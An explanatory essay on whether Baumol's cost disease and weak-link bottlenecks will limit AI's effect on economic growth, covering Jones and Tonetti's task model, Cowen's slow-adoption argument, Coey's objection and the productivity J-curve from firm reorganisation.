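The Baumol effect is real but was modest in the past. It explains a good part of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s, but much less of the slow growth of the 2010s. The past may be a poor guide to AI, because spending shifts more quickly when the gap between fast and slow sectors is larger, and no large part of the US economy has yet outpaced the rest by anything close to 10% a year.

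### Will the slowest services take over?

Most of the historical drag on growth came from the shift away from farming, manufacturing and other goods production, which fell from 45% of the US economy in 1947 to 20% in 2019. That shift is largely over, because goods production can't fall another 25 percentage points from 20%. Any further drag now depends mainly on shifts among services.

Duernecker and colleagues divide services by how fast their labor productivity has grown since 1947. In progressive services, such as telecommunications, air transport and wholesale trade, it grew 2.35% a year, faster than in the production of goods. It grew only 0.33% a year in stagnant services, which include hospitals, education, restaurants and government. Stagnant services make up about three-fifths of all services, or nearly half of the economy.

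If stagnant services kept expanding until they were almost the whole economy, growth would fall close to zero. Duernecker and colleagues think this is unlikely because two effects roughly cancel out. As people get richer, they want more health care and education. In survey data on American households from 1999 to 2015, a household that is 10% richer spends about 8% more on goods and 11% to 12% more on stagnant services. But stagnant services also keep getting more expensive relative to progressive ones, so buyers shift toward progressive services. Stagnant services' share of all services rose until the 1970s and then levelled off.

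The researchers then simulate the economy through 2089, assuming each sector's productivity grows as it did between 1999 and 2019. Overall growth slows only slightly, from 0.81% a year in the first two decades to 0.74% in the last two. If stagnant services stop improving altogether, the decline is similar, from 0.73% to 0.65%.

They estimate that the elasticity between the two kinds of services is 1.03, just above one. At that value, if stagnant services became ten times as expensive relative to progressive ones and incomes stayed constant, relative spending on them would fall by only about 6%. The elasticity between goods and services as a whole is far lower, at about 0.27. That fits Baumol's story about factories and schools, but the goods sector is already small.

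The simulation does not include AI, but if its elasticity is right, it is fairly encouraging for those who expect AI to raise growth. AI might make progressive services much more productive. Those services would then keep most of their share of services spending as their prices fell, so their productivity gains would continue to count toward overall growth. However, one elasticity for two very broad groups is a poor guide to demand for particular products. People may not buy ten times as much legal advice or software when the price falls by nine-tenths.

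Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag on growth to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where some services with little productivity growth are expanding strongly.

A slow industry also may not stay slow. Baumol put retailing among the activities with relatively constant productivity, but between 1947 and 2019 its productivity grew 2.1% a year, slightly faster than productivity in goods production. Duernecker and colleagues even class the performing arts, which they group with museums and spectator sports, as progressive. Between the periods before and after 1983, however, 11 of the 37 service industries they compared went from progressive to stagnant, and only 4 went from stagnant to progressive.

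AI could plausibly transform some industries on the stagnant list. Productivity grew only 0.83% a year in computer systems design, 0.58% in data processing and 0.37% in legal services. If AI made productivity grow quickly in these industries, the slow-growing part of the economy would shrink, and Baumol's argument would apply only to what was left.

### Aghion, Jones and Jones on automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies Baumol's argument to AI. Charles Jones's work on the 150-year growth record raised the puzzle of the steady 2%. The three economists treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

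Unlike in Baumol's model, goods can move from the slow-growing sector to the fast-growing one as machines take over their production. This enlarges the automated part of the economy. But automated goods also get cheaper, which reduces their share of GDP, assuming an elasticity of substitution between goods below one. Whether the automated sector's share of GDP rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

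In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human work every year. Almost everything eventually becomes automated, but the automated goods are so cheap that they settle at around a third of GDP. People still earn the other two-thirds by doing the little that machines can't. Growth stays steady because each newly automated activity replaces an older one whose share has shrunk. (A similar argument applies to bottleneck tasks within a single company or product.)

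This helps explain how two centuries of automation could coincide with fairly constant growth. It also shows that Baumol's slowdown depends on the slow sector staying slow. The authors say economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to predict which force will be stronger.

The same process could also help workers. Syverson points out that if people shift their spending away from sectors with rapidly falling prices, slower sectors could hire the workers whom the fast ones no longer need. This has happened before in rich countries, when workers moved from farms to factories and later to services.

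### Tyler Cowen and the slow adopters

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is probably the best-known advocate of the view that Baumol's effect will restrain AI's contribution to growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that a big part of GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, and that these "won't adopt AI, or use it effectively, all that quickly". He adds that the economy will tilt further toward such sectors as AI improves.

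*AI's effect on the U.S. economy will be wildly uneven*, a syndicated column in the Butler Eagle, explains why some sectors adopt AI slowly. A programming consultancy that falls behind on AI will lose its customers within a year or two. But a state university that teaches badly may lose some students and still be there decades later. A nonprofit can live on bequests from donors who never learned of its failings. Civil servants may use AI to draft their emails and then enjoy the free time, since nothing forces the agency to reorganise.

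Cowen says that much of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector faces little danger of closing, and that together they are large enough to slow both AI adoption and economic growth. Prices fall in the sectors that do adopt AI, so graphic design might become almost free while Harvard's tuition stays the same or rises. GDP then comes mostly from sectors he calls "AI hesitant", which makes it harder for AI to keep raising growth.

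Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, and calls this "very much a guess". He seems to have kept this estimate. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of a keynote in which he again expects growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. After 30 years, that would leave the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself and says his forecast does not depend on AI models being disappointing.

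Baumol thought teaching was slow by nature, whereas Cowen thinks universities are slow because they can't easily go out of business and their professors have tenure. If Cowen is right, the obstacle could weaken over time as staff retire, governments change their rules or new competitors appear. He says that full use of AI in classrooms may have to wait for a generation of professors to retire.

Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* makes a similar case about Europe and combines both reasons. Governments there employ about a fifth of all workers. Tourism accounts for 10–20% of GDP in Spain, Italy and Greece, and visitors come for the hospitality, which AI can't easily provide. Age-related public spending is set to rise from 25% of GDP to 29% by 2070. The essay argues that strict employment laws will also slow AI's spread in the sectors where it could help most.

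Cowen's argument only partly applies to the productivity figures, because the headline number for business productivity leaves out government and nonprofit institutions. State universities, public agencies and nonprofit hospitals can help explain slow growth in GDP but not, at least directly, in business productivity. The slow sectors that directly affect business productivity are private ones such as restaurants, construction and doctors' practices. Many of these businesses can go bankrupt quite easily, so if they are slow to benefit from AI, a lack of competition is probably not the main reason.

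### Small now, or shrinking later

People who cite Baumol in debates about AI often combine two claims that could each be true without the other. The first is that the sectors AI is improving fastest are a small part of the economy today. The second is that these sectors' share of the economy shrinks as they improve.

Software, for example, makes up about 2% of the US economy. If software production became 10% more productive every year, that would add only about 0.2 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, before any spending had shifted.

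If people buy no extra software, relative to everything else, as it gets cheaper, its share falls from 2% to about 1.5% after three years, and it adds 0.15 percentage points to growth. After ten years its share is about 0.8%, and it adds less than 0.1 points. The falling share eventually removes more than half of software's contribution, but it removes only 0.05 points in the first three years.

Fast-growing sectors are a small part of the economy, and this explains much more about current growth than the decline in their share does. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, and large shifts in spending usually take longer. Slow adoption makes the affected part of the economy even smaller, because a hospital that hardly uses AI gains little from it, however good the models are.

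Shrinkage matters mainly for the future, where it is less certain. If the elasticity is below one, the contribution from AI-intensive sectors will fade unless AI keeps spreading to new ones. If it's above one, those sectors will grow, and today's small effect will be the start of an acceleration. Both cases would begin with a small contribution, so we can't tell from it which one we are in.

### Slower growth and higher living standards

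Coey (2025) accepts that Baumol's effect could bring growth down to zero but disputes what many people infer from it. In the essay's example, an economy makes only houses and computer code. Coding keeps improving, house building never does, and labor gradually moves into house building. Growth stops because code becomes so cheap that it makes up almost none of people's spending, so even enormous gains in coding add almost nothing to GDP. But people still have all that code, so Coey argues that they could be far richer than before, in an economy that AI has completely changed.

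Growth can indeed be close to zero after an enormous rise in output, but how large the rise can be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If spending starts out evenly divided between shirts and haircuts, output can grow at most by a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). When the two are perfect complements (σ = 0), extra shirts are useless without extra haircuts, and people end up with only twice as much of each. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy can grow fourfold before it stalls, and with an elasticity of 0.9, about a thousandfold. Growth eventually stops in all three cases, but most people would call only the last outcome radical abundance.

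Coey also argues that the elasticity can change. If one sector becomes extremely productive while another does not, people can make a lot of money by turning the first sector's output into a substitute for the second's. Recorded music came about in this way, and AI tutoring or medical advice might similarly replace parts of education and health care. Coey admits that code will never replace a house, and that people may insist on a human for some services.

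The objection works well against anyone who argues that slow growth means an economy much like today's. It does not refute the forecast of slow growth, which matters for reasons besides living standards. Coey acknowledges, for example, that falling growth may strain public budgets.

Baumol worried about this in 1967. He expected city budgets to grow indefinitely, even without waste or corruption, because cities mostly provide education, policing, health care and other services whose costs rise with wages. If the barbers in the example worked for the government, taxes would pay for haircuts. By year 25, people would have 83% more shirts and haircuts than they started with, but the government would have to collect 92% of all income in tax. Silicon Continent expects a milder version in Europe, where AI could raise private-sector wages and leave governments to choose between higher taxes, fewer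 services and larger deficits.

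## The view that the tasks AI cannot do limit total output

Baumol wrote about whole sectors, but his argument also applies to the tasks inside a single workplace. A radiologist, for example, does more than read scans. If software read every scan instantly, a hospital could still treat only as many patients as its staff had time to examine and advise, which makes these remaining tasks the hospital's weak links.

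In Cowen's account, universities and public agencies hold growth back because they are slow to adopt AI. But a company with many tasks that AI cannot do can adopt AI eagerly, use it well and still produce only slightly more than before.

### Why automation did not speed up growth in the past

Steady growth is hard to explain in a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues take as their starting point. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, and output per worker grows at *g* / (1 − *α*), where *g* is the rate of technological progress and *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. That share rises as machines take over more tasks. If *g* is 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when *α* is one third and 3% when it is two thirds. Two centuries of automation should therefore have kept raising the growth rate, but growth and capital's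 share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues resolve this by assuming that tasks are complements. When a machine takes over a task in their model, the workers who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. Suppose 100 workers do 50 tasks, with two workers on each. If machines take over ten of the tasks, each of the other 40 gets 2.5 workers. The existing machines must also cover ten more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. Output rises as long as capital was more plentiful on the automated tasks before the change than labor was on the human ones.

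Automation therefore raises output mainly by freeing people to do more of what machines can't. The automated tasks become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, like the shirts in Baumol's economy, and this prevents explosive growth.

### The Jones–Tonetti production function

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti developed this idea into a model that they could fit to US data. In the March 2026 draft of their paper, Jones and Tonetti describe production with two equations, which look like this if we write the tasks as a list:

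*Y* = *Z* × ( Σ αᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y*ᵢ = ψₖᵢ *K*ᵢ + ψₗᵢ *L*ᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y* | Total output |
| *Y*ᵢ | Output of task *i*, such as the number of scans read |
| Σ | The sum over all tasks |
| αᵢ | How important task *i* is |
| σ | The elasticity of substitution between tasks, assumed to be below one |
| *K*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ | The capital and labor that work on task *i* |
| ψₖᵢ, ψₗᵢ | How much of task *i* one unit of capital or labor can do |
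| *Z* | Other influences on productivity, such as better product quality |

In the second equation, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a company uses whichever costs less for the same amount of work. In the first equation, the tasks are complements. A machine can replace the person who reads scans, but extra scan reading can't make up for a lack of surgery.

If a business has two equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, doubling its productivity at one task raises total output by 25%. Making it ten times as productive at that task raises output by 34%, and making it infinitely productive raises output by 35%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the early improvements because the other task then limits output.

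Jones and Tonetti based their elasticity of 0.3 mainly on studies of how readily companies replace labor with capital. Their baseline fell from 0.5 in slides from January 2026 to 0.2 by July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper. The lower the elasticity, the more weak links limit output.

### Infinitely productive software

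The model gives a simple formula for the most that an economy could gain from automating a particular group of tasks. Suppose the group accounts for a share *s* of all costs. In a competitive market, it also accounts for a share *s* of the sum in the first equation. Now let AI make these tasks infinitely productive. Because σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the group's part of the sum shrinks to zero and the whole sum falls to 1 − *s* of its earlier size. Raising this to the outer power, σ/(σ−1), shows that total output is multiplied by

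(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and to all mental work that a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume that this mental work is half of all labor. Since labor earns about two thirds of GDP, the mental work accounts for about one third of GDP.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive mental work |
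|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

(The paper gives 18% for mental work at an elasticity of 0.3, but 1.5 to the power 0.43 is 1.19.)

So if AI could write unlimited perfect software for free, output would get a one-time boost of less than 1%. Weak links greatly reduce the gain from large improvements but hardly affect the gain from small ones. If software becomes ten times as productive, output rises by 0.9% at an elasticity of 0.3, compared with 4.7% at an elasticity of one.

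A 19% gain from automating mental work, spread over 20 years, would raise growth by almost 0.9 percentage points a year, far more than Furman thinks AI is adding now. If growth has barely changed, the main reason must be that AI has so far taken over only a small part of this work.

The formula also holds the labor and capital on all other tasks fixed, as though the people whose jobs AI took over stopped working. This assumption matters a lot for mental work. If those people moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks would get twice as much labor, and the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% rather than 19%. Output could likewise double in the economy of shirts and haircuts, despite an elasticity of zero, because shirtmakers became barbers. Office workers can't all retrain as electricians or nurses, at least not quickly,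 so the true figure probably lies between 19% and 48%.

### When a small task fails

Output falls much more when a weak link becomes less productive than it rises when one improves by the same factor. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, highlights two results from Jones and Tonetti's paper. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68%. Jones and Tonetti reissued the paper on 23 November 2026 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American economists.

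These numbers depend heavily on the elasticity. The 68% figure assumes an elasticity of 0.2, while at 0.3 the same failure would cut output by 39%. Both figures describe the moment of failure, before anyone can move workers or find another supplier. Few real tasks are as hard to replace as the model assumes, though electricity may come close.

Neely's examples are from American aviation in November 2026. A newly installed router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the air traffic network with data, which grounded planes across the country. Days later, the system that Delta Air Lines uses to calculate the weight and balance of its aircraft failed, which delayed more than 1,000 flights.

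In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones warns that the benefits of AI may arrive slowly because many links need strengthening, but someone who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab would need to break only one.

### How automation contributed to growth since 1950

The historical half of the paper examines how much of past US growth came from automation. It finds that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch.

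Suppose a worker can sort a batch of mail for $10, while a machine costs $20 per batch. The machine gradually improves, and the company switches when the machine's cost falls to $10. The company saves nothing at first, because the machine costs as much as the worker, but it saves more as the machine keeps improving. If the machine gets 3.6% more productive every year, a batch costs about $7 after ten years and less than $5 after twenty, compared with $10 for a worker who never got any faster.

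This reasoning assumes that machines improve smoothly. A new AI model might do a task for a tenth of a worker's wage as soon as it is released, and switching to it would then bring a large gain immediately. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that such jumps can happen, but their accounting leaves them out. Their accounting may therefore fit generative AI less well than it fit tractors and machine tools.

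They divide TFP growth into two parts. One is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, together with any other improvements. The other is the extra boost from using machines, which is capital's share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. For US private businesses between 1950 and 2023, the figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Nobody can directly observe how fast machines have improved at thousands of tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that companies automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would by itself have raised the effective productivity of labor by about 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3%, so none of the increase is left to be explained by people getting better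 at the tasks themselves. Nearly all TFP growth must then have come from machines, which must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

One reason the measured improvement in people since 1950 is so small is that the official TFP figures already subtract the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti also think that a graduate today would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

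They then imagine that companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but that the machines already in use had kept improving at the same pace. In this scenario, 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears, and TFP rises by about 12% instead of roughly 2.4-fold. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, but people would still have had to do the other two thirds. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero.

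On this account, growth depends more on how many tasks machines can do than on how well they do them. A better AI coding model improves a task that machines already partly do, while robots that could rewire old buildings would add a new one. In the economic model, most long-run growth comes from automating new tasks.

### How reliable the 87% is

The weakest part of the evidence is the measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature for each industry, but instead asked ChatGPT to list a hundred or more essential tasks in an industry and estimate what fraction of each task machines did in different decades. In their January draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results.

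The results are very sensitive to the estimated speed of automation. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines in private business improved just 0.1 points a year faster than people, not 3.6. People and other improvements would then account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and there would be little reason to think that freezing automation would have slowed growth much. Nobody has an independent series going back to 1950 to check ChatGPT's estimates against, and a factor of two is not a large error for a question like "what share of retail work was automated in 1957?"

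The loss from freezing automation also depends on the choice of elasticity. At 0.1, the loss is 57% of TFP growth. At 0.5, it is 134%, which means TFP would have fallen since 1950. According to the January draft, which used the higher elasticity, essentially all of the growth would have vanished.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that companies tend to automate the tasks that use the most labor. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. And they assume that if nobody could automate anything new, inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same rate. Inventors would more likely have turned to making workers better at the remaining tasks, so the true loss from stopping new automation would have been smaller than they estimate.

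The results also vary a lot between industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of later TFP growth in carmaking, 50% in retail and only 20% in the computer industry. In farming, a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated 28%. The general claim that growth depends on extending machines to new tasks is plausible and fits the history of farms and factories, but the figure of 87% is much less certain.

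### Two simulations of the future

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti run the model forward and add research, which uses part of the economy's output to produce ideas. Ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive, so companies automate more tasks. Output then rises, and some of it pays for more research. Jones calls this loop a flywheel. The growing difficulty of finding ideas and the remaining weak links both slow it.

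In one simulation, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate they have across private business since 1950. In the other, they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Slides from Jones's May 2026 talk have newer numbers than the March draft.

| | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue: growth around 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
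| Past trends continue: income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| The whole economy improves like computing: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| The whole economy improves like computing: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The January draft had put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, so the estimate fell and then rose again within a few months. In all three versions, if past trends continue, people will barely notice the acceleration for decades.

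In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the whole economy improves like computing, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must stop being useful before then. Jones and Tonetti are struck by how long the explosion in income takes even under these extreme assumptions.

This faster simulation starts in about 2020 with growth already above 4%. Actual US growth has been about half that, so the economy is not on this path, though it could join it later. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mixture. But the simulations are so far apart that the model alone gives little indication of whether growth in 2040 will be 2% or 13%. That depends on how quickly machines improve at tasks outside computing, a rate the model takes as given.

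### What happens to the last tasks

Over the very long run, everything depends on whether people keep any essential tasks at all. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

| The last human tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| A few percent of tasks always need people | Falls to zero | About 0.5% a year |
| Machines can do every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |
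| The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Stays at about 38% | High but steady, or explosive if machines improve as fast as in computing |

If some tasks always need people, the economy ends up where Baumol predicted. Machines do almost everything at almost no cost, nearly all income goes to workers, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at their work. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% assumption by introspection. Tasks they think people might keep for at least several decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal.

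Living standards could still rise greatly before growth slows to 0.5%. If all tasks initially cost the same and 95% of them become infinitely productive, output rises 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, even if no workers move to the remaining tasks.

When the human share shrinks but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how much the gains from new ideas feed back into producing more ideas. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at Φ*n* / (1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. They estimate that Φ is 0.95 if past trends continue and 2.06 if the whole economy improves like computing.

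With population growth of 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year. This figure deserves little weight, because the formula is very sensitive when Φ is close to one. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%. Growth also approaches 19% so slowly that it would still be only about 3% many decades from now.

If past trends continue, the three possibilities will look the same for the next 75 years. Even with perfect statistics, an economist in 2090 might be unable to tell whether growth would eventually explode or stop, so we can't tell from today's ordinary growth figures either.

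The case for explosive growth also shows that weak links delay gains without necessarily reducing them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the more strongly tasks complement one another, the more of the total gain arrives at the end, when machines can do the last bottleneck tasks.

### Bottlenecks in research

The feedback loop accelerates only if AI speeds up research, and research has its own bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who worked with Aghion and Charles Jones on the automation model, made this argument in 2025. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises it as an extension of Baumol's argument, in which any research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

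If AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up half the cost of research, and scientists' work on everything else stayed the same, the formula for software implies that research output would rise by 35% at an elasticity of 0.3 and double at 0.5. Either gain would be very valuable, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested something far larger, a "country of geniuses in a data center". Charles Jones describes a version with billions of virtual research assistants that work 100 times faster than people.

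Mathematics may have fewer of these bottlenecks than any other science, because a computer can check a proof. A new drug has to be tested in patients for months or years, and better software can't cut that to a week. AI's record in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much it will speed up the research that matters most for GDP, such as research on medicines, materials and energy.

Evidence from drug companies fits this view. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies finding that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms with enough expertise to filter out its false leads. Expert judgment is then the bottleneck. They also cite a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. The threefold difference probably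 overstates how much AI helps, because the most productive scientists may have been the first to adopt it, and a paper isn't necessarily a useful discovery.

Research bottlenecks explain little about growth in 2026, because even a brilliant discovery usually takes years to reach factories and hospitals. But they matter for forecasts, because anyone who expects AI research to make growth explode has to explain what will happen to the slow steps. Bazzichi and colleagues mention a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

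### Charles Jones on the next 30 years

In his essay in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones explains what he thinks this means for someone starting a career today. He describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth and another in which it amounts to business as usual, and he expects the outcome to fall somewhere between them. He writes that annual growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

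He bases his caution partly on the history of computers. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not grown by the same factor. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. AI is now taking over some of those decisions, so the comparison with computers may understate what AI can do.

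Jones's other examples show how long automation can take. In 2005, self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. More than 20 years later, most drivers are still human. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. The weak-link model can explain this. When AI does part of a job well, the parts that still need a person become more valuable, so pay can rise even if machines do three quarters of the tasks. If AI can do the whole job, as with driving for Uber, pay falls.

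Jones nonetheless thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after the essay was in proofs.

Other economists who doubt that growth will explode soon still expect more than Cowen's half a point. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They describe even that rate, about twice the current one, as massive.

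The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the basic structure of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is mainly about when robots will match people at general physical work. Bayesian Investor thinks this will happen by about 2030, whereas the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later.

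## The view that gains come only after firms reorganise

Some economists think AI can already do far more than companies get out of it, because most companies still organise their work as they did before they had it. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that this, rather than any weakness in the models, is the main reason the promised disruption has not yet arrived. A report that AI drafts in a minute may still wait a week for the same approvals as before. On this view, many of the bottlenecks come from how a firm arranges its work, and the firm can remove them, but only slowly and at considerable cost.

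The argument is about general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. After buying the equipment, a firm still has the harder work of designing new processes, retraining staff, adapting its other software and giving managers time to learn what the technology is good for. The two standard precedents, electric motors and computers, took decades to raise productivity.

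### Electric motors in American factories

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. By 1929, electric motors provided 78% (Devine, 1983), 45 years after a factory first used one.

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to electrify mostly kept this arrangement and used a few large motors to turn sections of the shafting. They saved some energy, but the machines stayed where they were. In the 1920s, many firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. The machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so engineers could lay them out on a single floor in the order the work was done. Buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support the shafts, and one department could make changes without shutting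 down the whole plant.

The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this redesign to a sudden rise in US manufacturing productivity growth. TFP had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

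Manufacturers were slow to electrify because their old plants still worked and it rarely paid to scrap them. Electricity from the grid also became much cheaper only after about 1914.

The labour market also changed, however. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept their workers longer, which David and Wright think also raised productivity. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David 1990) estimates that the growth of electric motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. The precedent is good evidence that a technology can take a generation to raise productivity, but weaker evidence about the size of the gain.

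### Computers from 1987 to the late 1990s

When Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was missing from the productivity statistics, companies had been buying computers for about two decades. US labor productivity grew about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994. Growth rose to about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell below 1.5% over the following decade.

Some of the surge came directly from the makers of computers and chips, whose own productivity was rising very fast, and required no reorganisation by other firms. But there is also evidence that other firms had built up valuable assets around their computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, cite a 2002 study in which each dollar of computers that a firm owned was associated with as much as $12 of extra stock market value. Since the computers alone would not be worth that much, the likely explanation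 is that firms with many computers had also invested in new processes and trained staff, and that investors valued these too. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $4, and the association may arise simply because well-run firms buy more computers.

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) find that electricity spread more broadly than computers, while the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. Given these differences, there is no standard lag we could apply to AI.

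### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, 5 of them redesign the firm's processes around AI instead. They then return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise the firm's output to 3% above where it started.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Know-how created, at cost | Output including know-how |
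|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0m | none | $10.0m |
| 1 | 95 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m |
| 2 | 95 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m |
| 3 | 100 | $10.3m | none | $10.3m |

Statisticians don't count the 5 workers' two years of redesigning processes as investment, though they could have counted a machine built in that time. The firm therefore seems to employ the same 100 people and produce less. Measured labor productivity falls 5% in the first year and jumps 8.4% in the third, so on a graph it forms a rough J, dipping and then climbing above its starting point. If the know-how is counted as output, productivity never falls, and it rises only 3% in the third year.

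The same omission later makes TFP look too high. In year 3, the firm has the same workers and machines as at the start and produces 3% more, so statisticians credit the whole 3% to TFP. But the firm is also using know-how that cost $1 million. If that asset has to bring in $200,000 a year to pay for itself before it goes out of date, 2 of the 3 percentage points are an ordinary return on investment, and TFP has really risen by only 1%. (Labor productivity is correct by then, since the workers do produce 3% more per hour.)

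For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth is approximately

(know-how's share of income × growth of the stock of know-how) − (share of output spent on new know-how × growth of that spending)

Early on, spending on new know-how grows quickly and the stock of existing know-how is small. If firms spend 2% of output on new know-how and that spending grows 30% a year, while existing know-how earns 1% of income and grows 20% a year, measured growth is too low by 0.4 points (0.6 from the spending minus 0.2 from the existing know-how). Later, the contribution from existing know-how becomes the larger of the two, and measured growth is too high. In the long run, spending and the stock grow at the same rate and the error disappears.

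### How much growth could be hidden

The formula implies that hidden investment lowers measured growth only while that investment keeps rising. A constant amount lowers the level of measured output but not its growth rate.

In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated whether hidden investment linked to AI could account for the slowdown in US growth. GDP had grown 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a gap worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies had spent an estimated $26–39 billion on AI in 2016, so hidden investment of 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount could have filled the gap. They thought this possible for 2017 but not for earlier years. But to hide half a point of growth every year, hidden investment would have to rise by about another $107 billion each year.

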